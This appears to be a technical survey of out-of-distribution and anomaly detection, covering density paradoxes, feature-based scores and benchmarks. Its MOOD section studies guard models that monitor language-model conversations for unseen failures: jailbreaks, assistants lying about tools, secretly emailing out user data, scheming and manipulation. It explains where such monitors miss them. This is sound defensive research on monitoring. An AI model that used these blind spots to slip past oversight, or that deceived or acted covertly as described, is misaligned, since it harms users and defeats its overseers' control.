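Samples from a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian also form a thin shell. Their average squared distance from the centre is 100, since each feature contributes 1, and about 99.5% of them are between 8 and 12 from the centre. Only about one in 10¹⁵ is within 5.

The density, however, is highest at the centre. At distance r, it is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as high at the centre as at a distance of 10. Samples are rare there because there is so little space. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r⁹⁹, so the probability of landing in it is proportional to

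r⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2)

which is largest at r = √99, or about 9.95.

Even with the exact density, a density detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag inputs more than about 11.2 from the centre and accept everything closer, including the centre. The kNN detector, which handled the ring well, does no better here. With 1,000 training points, the centre is about 8 from its nearest training point, while a typical sample is about 11 from its own, so the detector scores the centre as more normal than the samples.

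Real faults can produce inputs near the centre of the data, where the detector accepts them. For example, suppose a monitoring system replaces each missing sensor reading with that sensor's average. If all 100 sensors fail at once, the detector receives the exact centre of the data and gives it the most normal score possible. Accepting points near the centre would hardly matter if anomalies were spread evenly over space, because almost none would land there.

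### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in real images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They tested generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new samples from it. Some of these models can also compute the density at a given image, usually called the image's likelihood.

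Much of the work used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size and trains f so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches space around x.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports that Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits,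 which averaged 1.833 bits per dimension compared with 2.958 for clothing.

Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. Averaging five copies of Glow didn't correct the reversal. It disappeared when the datasets were swapped, as a model trained on house numbers gave them a higher likelihood than it gave CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

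The house numbers had a much higher volume term, but that difference was not the only cause. The problem remained when Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow in which the term is the same for every image. They proposed that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with a similar average image but less variation around it. As this explanation predicts, reducing the contrast of images, which moves every pixel closer to mid-grey, raised their likelihood.

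Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a more general explanation by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q the distribution of anomalies and M the model. The average log-likelihood of normal data minus that of anomalies is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how far the model is from a distribution and is zero for a perfect match. H is entropy, which measures how varied the data are. A good model makes KL(P‖M) small, but the total can still be negative if the anomalies are much less varied than the normal data.

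For example, let the normal data P be a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, and let the anomalies Q be a Gaussian with the same centre but half the standard deviation. If the model M fits P perfectly, KL(Q‖M) is 31.8 and KL(P‖M) is 0. The entropy difference H(Q) − H(P) is −69.3. The sum is −37.5, so the average log-likelihood of the anomalies is 37.5 nats higher than that of the normal data. Yet the anomalies lie at a distance of about 5 from the centre, where normal samples almost never occur.

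Other researchers have blamed flaws in the models. According to Kim and Yoon, Kirichenko and colleagues traced the failure to the way certain flows divide up an image, and reduced it by changing that design. Imperfect models may well make the problem worse, but the Gaussian example shows that it can arise even in a model with no errors.

### Typicality tests

One response is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on the idea of a typical set, the region where samples from a distribution nearly always fall. A batch of m inputs counts as typical if its average negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy of the model:

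|(1/m) Σᵢ (−log p(xᵢ)) − H| ≤ ε

They estimated H from the training data and set ε using batches of held-out normal data. For a single input at distance r from the centre of a standard Gaussian with d features, the left side is ½ |d − r²|. With 100 features, this is 50 at the centre and close to 0 at distances near 10, so the test would flag the centre.

The test worked much better on larger batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten such images, but about 1% of normal batches. A monitor could use it to detect a lasting change in its inputs, but it would often miss a single strange image.

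The test also fails when anomalies have ordinary likelihoods. Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, assigned CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. With PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches that each contained 25 pictures of letters.

In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, an input with one feature at 10 and the other 99 at zero is 10 from the centre, about as far as an ordinary sample, so its likelihood is typical. But a value 10 standard deviations from the mean is extremely unusual, and a simple range check would catch it. A typicality test uses only the input's likelihood, so it can't distinguish this input from an ordinary sample.

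### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble goes deeper, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates from x to z = f(x), the density becomes

p(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

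Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 10 centimetres. The density is the same for every side length. If we record area instead, the density at the largest tiles is a tenth of that at the smallest, because a small change in side length changes the area of a large tile more than that of a small one. A density detector that uses area would therefore flag the largest tiles first, while one that uses side length would give the same tiles equal scores.

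The same applies to the Gaussian, whose density at the centre falls from its highest value to zero if we describe each sample by its distance from the centre and its direction.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive everywhere in a convex space, a change of coordinates can make it equal nearly any positive score one chooses. Stretching or squeezing a single feature is enough. With at least two features, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A typicality test has the same weakness because it also uses density.

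An image made of random pixels illustrates the problem. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and even fewer are a particular dark grey. To a person, the white pixels are the obvious anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so the density is the same for both. A detector that used the exact density would flag only the dark grey pixels.

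Le Lan and Dinh conclude from this that a density detector always relies on an assumption about which coordinates are right, and that developers should state that assumption. An engineer may have good reasons to prefer one description of the data, but those reasons can't come from the density.

The argument does not apply to regions with zero density, because changing coordinates only multiplies or divides a density by a positive number. The hole in the ring therefore stays empty, even if it is no longer inside the hull in the new coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh accept that an input outside the support is arguably an anomaly, but point out that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. Most learned density models also assign every input a positive density, so in practice the ranking of points in a gap can still depend on the coordinates.

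The density ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x) from the first section doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities at x by the same factor, which cancels. But the usual guess for p_ood is that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, and that guess does depend on the coordinates, because square tiles spread evenly by side length are not spread evenly by area.

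### Work in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that improving a density model can make it worse at detecting anomalies. In their simplest example, normal data have a mean of 0, anomalies have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct model is centred at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same density, and its AUROC is 0.86. Moving the centre far to the left makes the model fit the data badly, but larger values then have lower density, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. They also trained flows of different sizes on CelebA and found no consistent link between how well a flow fitted the faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images. The diffusion transformer, a more recent kind of generative model, also failed badly in their tests.

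*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) found that the reversal was consistently rare across 47 tabular datasets. The paper attributes this to tables having fewer features than images, with weaker correlations between those features. A developer monitoring a few dozen sensor readings therefore has less reason to distrust likelihood than one monitoring camera images, although the reversal could still occur if the sensors are strongly correlated.

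For images, Kim and Yoon compared several proposed corrections using the same type of flow. One accounts for each image's complexity, measured by how well the image compresses. Another compares the flow's likelihood with that from a second, background model. They also tested a score that doesn't use the flow, but uses a network trained on ImageNet to measure how similar an image's features are to those of the training images. The table gives the AUROC for some of their tests.

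| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.995 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.989 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 |

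Reversing the likelihood score would fix the first row but ruin the second. The corrections help with house numbers, the best-known failure, but each does worse than chance in at least one other row. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises such corrections for reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its proposed method compares batches of inputs using the likelihoods from many parts of a model, so it doesn't solve the problem for single inputs.

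Kim and Yoon's own method adds random noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images whose features are less similar to the training data. It scored at least 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets tested. But a version that gave the flow only the noise did about as well, and so did feature similarity alone. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from the similarity score.

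To show that the flow contributes something, they replaced the similarity scores with artificial ones whose AUROC was only about 0.76. Their method then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But all three tests used house numbers as the normal data, and the flow's likelihood alone had already scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs.

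## Monitors that read a neural network's features

Most monitors for images and text score a network's output, or the features in one of its later layers, instead of the raw input. In Kim and Yoon's tests, comparing features separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, even where pixel likelihoods had failed. But features contain only the information the network retains from its input, and training does little to preserve details that don't help with its task. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce familiar features, and no score based on those features can then flag it.

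### Why not score the raw input?

Distances between raw inputs are a poor guide to whether their content is similar. Moving a dog two pixels to the left changes almost every number in a photograph but not its content. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. Dario and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate the distribution of images directly, and that detecting new kinds of content requires a method that can interpret it. A trained network already does some of that interpreting, and it computes its features anyway, so scoring them usually takes little extra computation.

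### Four scores and the regions they accept

Let z be the list of features in a classifier's last layer before the output. For each class k, the network computes a logit, ℓₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ, before the softmax step.

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

score = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

If the monitor requires a top probability of at least t, it accepts an input as class k when

Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(ℓⱼ − ℓₖ) ≤ (1 − t)/t

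The left side is a convex function of z, so the accepted region for each class is convex, and it is usually unbounded. With two classes, the monitor flags only a strip along the boundary between them and accepts everything on either side, however far it is from the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows this on "two moons", a dataset of two interlocking crescents, where an ordinary classifier was certain everywhere except at the boundary.

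The energy score uses the overall size of the logits:

score = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 99% and an energy of −6.0. Logits of 1, −4 and −5 give the same probabilities but an energy of −1.0, so the second input looks more unusual. The sum inside the formula makes the *flagged* region convex, and the monitor accepts everything outside that region. An energy score can therefore flag an empty area in the middle of feature space, which a detector with a convex accepted region can't do. But it also accepts any input with one very large logit, even if the input is far from all the training data.

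The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class. As Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe it, the developer computes the mean μ_c of each class's features and a single covariance matrix Σ, which all the classes share:

score = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The accepted region is a set of identical ellipsoids, one around each class mean. It can exclude the gaps between classes but not a hole inside a class.

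A kNN detector in feature space commonly uses the distance from an input's feature vector z to its k-th nearest training point. With k = 1, it accepts every z within a fixed distance of at least one training point, so the accepted region can follow almost any shape.

| Score | Accepted region in feature space | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | One convex region per class, usually unlimited | Confident answers far from the data |
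| Energy | Everything outside one convex region | Inputs with one very large logit |
| Mahalanobis per class | Identical ellipsoids | Holes and bends within a class |
| kNN | Any shape | Holes narrower than the threshold distance |

These shapes describe the regions only in feature space. The network's mapping is non-linear, so the same regions can have very different shapes in input space.

*CORE* (2026) points out that logits reflect only the part of z that affects the classification. MSP and energy therefore miss an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits, even if the rest of its features are unusual. Distance scores use all of z, but in *CORE*'s tests their results varied the most between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image recognition. Logit scores were the most consistent.

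### Short feature vectors

Müller and Hein found one reason why the Mahalanobis score works for some networks and not others. They tested the score on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, the score missed 58.2% of the NINCO images when computed from one network's features and 31.3% when computed from another's. The first network was the better classifier, with 87.1% accuracy compared with 84.5%.

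In the network with the worse result, the length of the feature vector varied far more than it would under a Gaussian. Images with longer vectors got higher anomaly scores whether or not they were familiar. An image of a single colour, such as black, tends to produce weak activations and a short vector, so the detector may accept it. For the same reason, the detector may accept anomalies near the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, where almost no data falls.

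Dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, so that only its direction matters, improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. With the best network, the detector missed 18.4% of the NINCO images.

### An isolation forest on class probabilities

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) trained image classifiers on five datasets and fitted an isolation forest to each classifier's class probabilities for held-out normal images. They then tested each forest on six sets of unfamiliar images.

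| Normal images | Classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Both methods averaged 0.85. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the CIFAR-10 outputs, the ten classes formed tight clusters and the unfamiliar images were scattered between them, which may explain why the forest did well on that dataset. A forest can flag a gap between dense clusters if each tree contains enough points from each cluster.

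With 100 classes, a subsample of 256 has only two or three outputs per class, too few to form a dense cluster. This may partly explain the poor CIFAR-100 result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the forest beat MSP on 196 kinds of car.

A classifier trained to tell normal outputs from those for photographs of food did better than either method, with an average AUROC of 0.92. It had the advantage of training on labelled anomalies, although food photographs weren't among the test images.

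### Features can remove a hole or hide it

A network trained to tell the inner part of the ring from the outer part may learn each point's distance from the centre, which is the change of coordinates that reveals the hole.

A network needs only the horizontal coordinate to tell the left half of the ring from the right half. If it keeps only that coordinate, it gives the centre the same value as the normal points directly above and below the hole, so neither kNN nor an exact density estimate would find the centre unusual. MSP would flag the centre because it lies on the boundary between the two halves, but it would flag those normal points too.

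Researchers call the second outcome feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as the network mapping some unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which gives them the same distances and densities. One remedy is to limit how much each layer can distort distances, so that different inputs stay apart. On the two moons, DUE, a model of this kind, had low uncertainty on the training data and high uncertainty between the crescents and away from them. When the researchers replaced its network with an ordinary one, its uncertainty far from the data was low again.

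Li and colleagues trained a network on real images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, an image model trained on a huge collection of internet images, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible. That may be too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate unfamiliar features that are surrounded by familiar ones, which a linear classifier can't do.

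A second source of error, larger for some networks, was the use of directions in feature space that did little to distinguish unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues used only the directions that distinguished them best, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

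Detectors that use logits also failed in some cases. They gave images of striped textures about the same confidence as normal images. They gave low confidence to photographs containing several ImageNet objects, so they could hardly tell them from new classes, with an AUROC of around 0.6. A test on text used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and checked whether its uncertainty scores could detect examples from a different dataset for the same task. At a 5% false alarm rate, the scores missed more than 95% of these examples, no better than guessing.

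### What training throws away

Collapse can be severe when all the training images come from one source, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. If every image comes from the same microscope, the features that identify a microscope image don't help to tell the classes apart, because every class shares them. Training then tends to discard these features, and the network may represent a photograph of a dog much like a tissue sample.

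They measured this with the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. In six of eight single-source datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. They prove that kNN scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs will be nearly the same if both barely vary outside those few directions and look alike within them. They make similar arguments for Mahalanobis distance, MSP and energy.

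In practice, the collapse didn't remove all of the signal. In 38 of 40 tests with standard training, unfamiliar inputs still varied more than normal ones outside the main directions. To preserve more of the signal, Yang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce some of DINOv2's features as well as classify images. At a 5% false alarm rate, this lowered kNN's miss rate on images from other sources by 12.9 percentage points on average, and the Mahalanobis score's by 11.6 points.

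A detector that used DINOv2's features directly missed only 1.1% of images from other sources, but 81.2% of images from new classes within the same source. A detector for microscope slides needs features that identify a disease as well as those that identify a slide.

Late in training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse. Researchers disagree about whether this helps OOD detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that more collapse improves detection but makes features less useful for new tasks. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), adding a penalty that pulled each class together lowered the average detection AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937, while classification improved.

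The difference Ray found is small and comes from a single normal dataset, CIFAR-10. Ray also trained part of the detector on 5,000 images of house numbers, and one of the three test sets consisted of other images from the same collection. Both findings could be right. Making classes tighter leaves more empty space between them where unfamiliar inputs can land, but it also erases differences within a class that might have revealed an anomaly.

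Even without a collapse, a network may have no feature for something new. According to the "familiarity hypothesis", detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that this causes consistent misses when an anomaly is something the network can't represent. For example, an otherwise normal image with a strange object in one corner could keep all its familiar features and so be missed. The paper's method looks for parts of the input that the familiar features don't explain. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the classifier's last step also contributes to misses, because small weights there suppress features that could have revealed an unknown class. They improved detection by using the features from both before and after that step.

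### Recent results on images

Current detectors easily find images that are obviously different from the known classes, but they still miss many images from classes similar to the known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can compare images with text, to score an image partly by how well it matches texts chosen to describe things outside the known classes.

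| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 60.1% |

Müller and Hein's best network missed far fewer of the NINCO images (18.4%) using only a Mahalanobis score on rescaled features. This shows how much the choice of network can matter, but not that the Mahalanobis score is the better method, because the networks differ.

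### Activations in a language model

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether a language model's features, usually called activations, could be used to detect a change in its behaviour. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer accurately when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with accurate answers, then tested them on harder questions and names that were not in the fitting data.

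On the model's activations, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.871 and LOF averaged 0.846. The researchers reported isolation forest results only for features that estimate how much each part of the model affected its answer. On those features, the forest scored 0.756, the Mahalanobis distance 0.805 and LOF 0.849. The forest had only 20 trees, which may have lowered its score.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. The Mahalanobis distance on activations scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten, which implies an average of just under 0.6 on the other three. In one of those three, a set of science questions, more than 95% of the correct answers were "true" in the training data and more than 95% were "false" in the test data. A harmless change of that size can easily hide the change a monitor is meant to detect.

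### The MOOD benchmark

Developers of language models often use a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. A guard model may fail on kinds of misbehaviour that its training data didn't cover. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OOD detectors could help.

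Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it's hard to find a kind of failure the data didn't include. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, and kept seven kinds of failure out of it for testing. They call the benchmark Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD). Such failures may still have appeared in the general text on which the underlying language models were originally trained.

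The benchmark covers four types of detector:

- An ensemble trains five guard models and uses the highest of their scores.
- A perplexity detector uses a language model trained on safe conversations and measures how poorly it predicts the words of a new one.
- A Mahalanobis detector fits a single Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe conversations, taken at the end of each conversation.
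- A model trained to follow instructions rates how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable.

Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with most of these detectors by adding the scores:

score = guard score + λ × OOD score

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, without using any of the seven new failures. They set each threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations like those in the training data. Each threshold therefore depends on the 22 or so highest-scoring conversations, so the actual false alarm rate could easily be 0.8% or 1.2%.

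The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: a disguised harmful request succeeds | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools: the assistant lies about a failed or non-existent software function | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use: it secretly takes an action, such as emailing out user data | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
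| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming: its reasoning reveals a hidden harmful goal | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling: it steers the user towards harm | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

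The paper reports that adding both detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already handled well. For the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, so the monitor still missed about three in five cases.

The other two types of detector helped less. The five guard models in the ensemble made much the same mistakes, and their average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard. Adding the instruction-following model's certainty rating raised the average to 41.2%, though the rating alone reached only 10.3%.

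OOD detection improved small monitors as much as a large increase in size did. A guard model built on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 29.3%. Adding both detectors raised recall to 36.7%, while a guard model with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0% without them.

The Gemma models don't show the same advantage. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, reached 34.8% recall with both detectors, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard, with 27 billion parameters, alone. Adding both detectors to the largest guard raised its recall by only 0.4 points, although the Mahalanobis detector alone added 2.6. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

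The gain also depends on the threshold. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, adding both detectors to the 9-billion-parameter guard raised recall by 1.8 points. With a limit of 2%, adding both raised it by 6.1 points, while adding only the Mahalanobis detector raised it by 12.2.

### Failures that still looked normal

With both detectors, the monitor flagged 0.7% of the lies about tools and 0.6% of the insecure code. It flagged 1% of safe conversations, so it was less likely to flag these failures than normal behaviour.

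The perplexity detector misses lies about a failed function because it averages over the whole conversation. Such a lie may take only one ordinary sentence at the end of a long exchange, so the average hardly changes. A sycophantic reply changes the average more because flattery makes many of its words unusual.

Feng and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of the activations that the Mahalanobis detector uses from their largest Qwen guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so they most closely resembled the training data. The guard model could already place many of these replies towards the unsafe end, and the Mahalanobis detector added only about six points of recall for each type.

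An audit also suggests that controlling replies are less novel than the other failures. Another language model checked a sample of the guard's training conversations and classified 7.8% as matching the description of controlling, compared with less than 3% for every other failure. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to classification errors.

Tool failures and insecure code lay far from the line, and the paper reports the largest relative improvements for them, though from baselines near zero. For insecure code, recall on the largest Qwen model rose from 0.0% to 3.2%. The largest absolute gains were for jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%. A failure can stand out on a two-dimensional map and still have an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, because normal variation in thousands of other activations can hide the difference.

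Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model loses distinctions it didn't need in training, which would make some new failures look familiar. But training as a guard also helped the detector. Adding the Mahalanobis detector gave an average recall of 44.8% when it used the guard's activations, compared with only 39.4% when it used activations from the original Gemma model, before that training. The guard's training may have erased some useful differences while making others clearer.

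The Mahalanobis detector also can't exclude a gap between two groups of safe conversations, because it accepts everything inside a single ellipsoid. Adding the guard's score doesn't help if the guard's last step is linear, as it usually is in such classifiers, because the accepted region is still convex and so it still contains the gap. LOF or kNN could in principle exclude the gap, but MOOD's experiments didn't include them.

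An alternative is to use more varied training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by training guards on six of the seven failures and measuring recall on the seventh. They compared each guard with a group of guards that had each learned one extra failure, counting a conversation as caught if any guard in the group flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, training on all six together gave 82% recall on scheming, compared with 58% for the group, and 41% on hidden tool use, compared with 24%. Recall on sycophancy was about the same, and recall on jailbreaks was lower, at 61% compared with 69%. Variety may help more than these figures suggest, because each guard in the group was allowed its own 1% false-alarm rate, which gave the group an advantage.

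### The cost of flagging harmless novelty

Li and colleagues argue that developers should often want a model to handle an unfamiliar input, such as a noisy image or a scan from a new hospital, instead of flagging it. Some image benchmarks now test for this. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes a "full-spectrum" test, which counts altered versions of familiar classes as normal and only new classes as anomalies.

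MOOD's test of harmless novelty uses 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector added. If one in 100 safe conversations were in Swahili, the overall false alarm rate with the Mahalanobis detector would roughly double, from 1% to 2%, and half of all false alarms would affect Swahili speakers.

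Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the figure from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The Mahalanobis formula helps to explain why so few examples are enough. Suppose a group of m similar conversations joins n others in the training data, and q is their squared distance before they join. Afterwards, it is roughly

q / (1 + mq/n)

This can never exceed n/m, however strange the new conversations looked before they were added. With 40,000 training conversations and 20 additions, for example, the limit is 2,000.

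The repair works only for new kinds of input that someone has already noticed and judged harmless, and Swahili is the only harmless one in the benchmark. It also makes the detector accept more than Swahili. The accepted region is an ellipsoid, which is symmetric about its centre, so stretching it towards the Swahili conversations stretches it equally in the opposite direction, and nobody has checked what it now accepts there.

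## What comparisons on benchmark data show

A detector that misses anomalies in the hole of a ring-shaped dataset may still do well on real data. Marteau and colleagues modified the isolation forest to fix this problem, which helped a lot on their ring but very little on network attacks. How much interior anomalies matter depends on how common they are. Benchmark labels identify which records are anomalies, but not whether they lie in a gap inside the data or beyond its edge, so we have to infer their location from which detectors find them.

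### Artificial data

*RIFT* compares detectors on three artificial datasets. The first has two elongated clusters at right angles, with anomalies around two points. The second has the sparse and dense clouds described in the first section, with anomalies in a ring around the dense one. In the third, the anomalies form a single tight group. The table gives each detector's AUROC on each dataset.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | LOF | kNN | HBOS | ECOD | RIFT |
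|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.324 | 0.526 | 0.999 |
| Varying density | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.432 | 0.656 | 0.982 |
| Tight group of anomalies | 0.956 | 0.365 | 0.002 | 0.947 | 0.983 | 0.993 |

HBOS and ECOD, which score one feature at a time, do badly on the first two datasets. The anomalies there probably have ordinary values in each feature but unusual combinations of values. ECOD's high score on the tight group suggests that the group lies in a tail of the distribution.

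kNN had an AUROC of 0.002, meaning it rated almost every anomaly as more normal than almost every normal point. The researchers fitted each detector to the same data it scored, so the grouped anomalies lowered one another's anomaly scores under kNN, and under LOF once the group had more members than LOF's k. If kNN were fitted to data without anomalies, it would probably detect the group easily.

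The paper's own detector, also called RIFT, links all the training points with the shortest possible network that has no loops (a minimum spanning tree). It then scores a point x by adding up how large each link looks from x:

h(x) = Σₖ dₖ / ℓₖ

Here dₖ is the length of a link and ℓₖ is the distance from x to its far end. A low total means x is unusual. With one feature, the total equals the expected depth in an isolation forest, but with more features RIFT makes no cuts along the axes, so it produces no false corners.

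It would only partly fix the failure on the ring, however. By a rough calculation, the centre would rank among the most unusual 10% to 20% of points. That is much better than with an isolation forest, but a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would still miss it.

### Real tables

For real data, *RIFT* uses ADBench, a collection of labelled datasets that has been a standard test since 2022. The original ADBench study found that no detector consistently beat the rest, and the newer comparison agrees. It covers 47 datasets, of which 34 were small enough for every method to run. These are the average AUROCs on those 34:

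| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.756 |
| RIFT | 0.753 |
| kNN | 0.748 |
| One-class SVM | 0.734 |
| HBOS | 0.730 |
| ECOD | 0.721 |
| LOF | 0.648 |

The paper calls kNN "surprisingly effective" on real data. On average, kNN scored only 0.008 below the isolation forest, and it scored higher on 19 of the 34 datasets. LOF, which had a perfect score on data with varying density, ranked last of the 13 methods. Across all 47 datasets, the isolation forest and a faster version of RIFT both averaged 0.763.

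If most real anomalies lay in holes, we would expect ECOD to do badly and kNN to score much higher. That happened on three of the 34 datasets (letter, vowels and Wilt), where kNN and LOF both beat the isolation forest and ECOD by more than 0.1. On Wilt, kNN scored 0.689, the isolation forest 0.462 and ECOD 0.394, so the last two tended to rate the anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Interior anomalies would produce this pattern, but anomalies just outside a dense cluster could produce a similar one.

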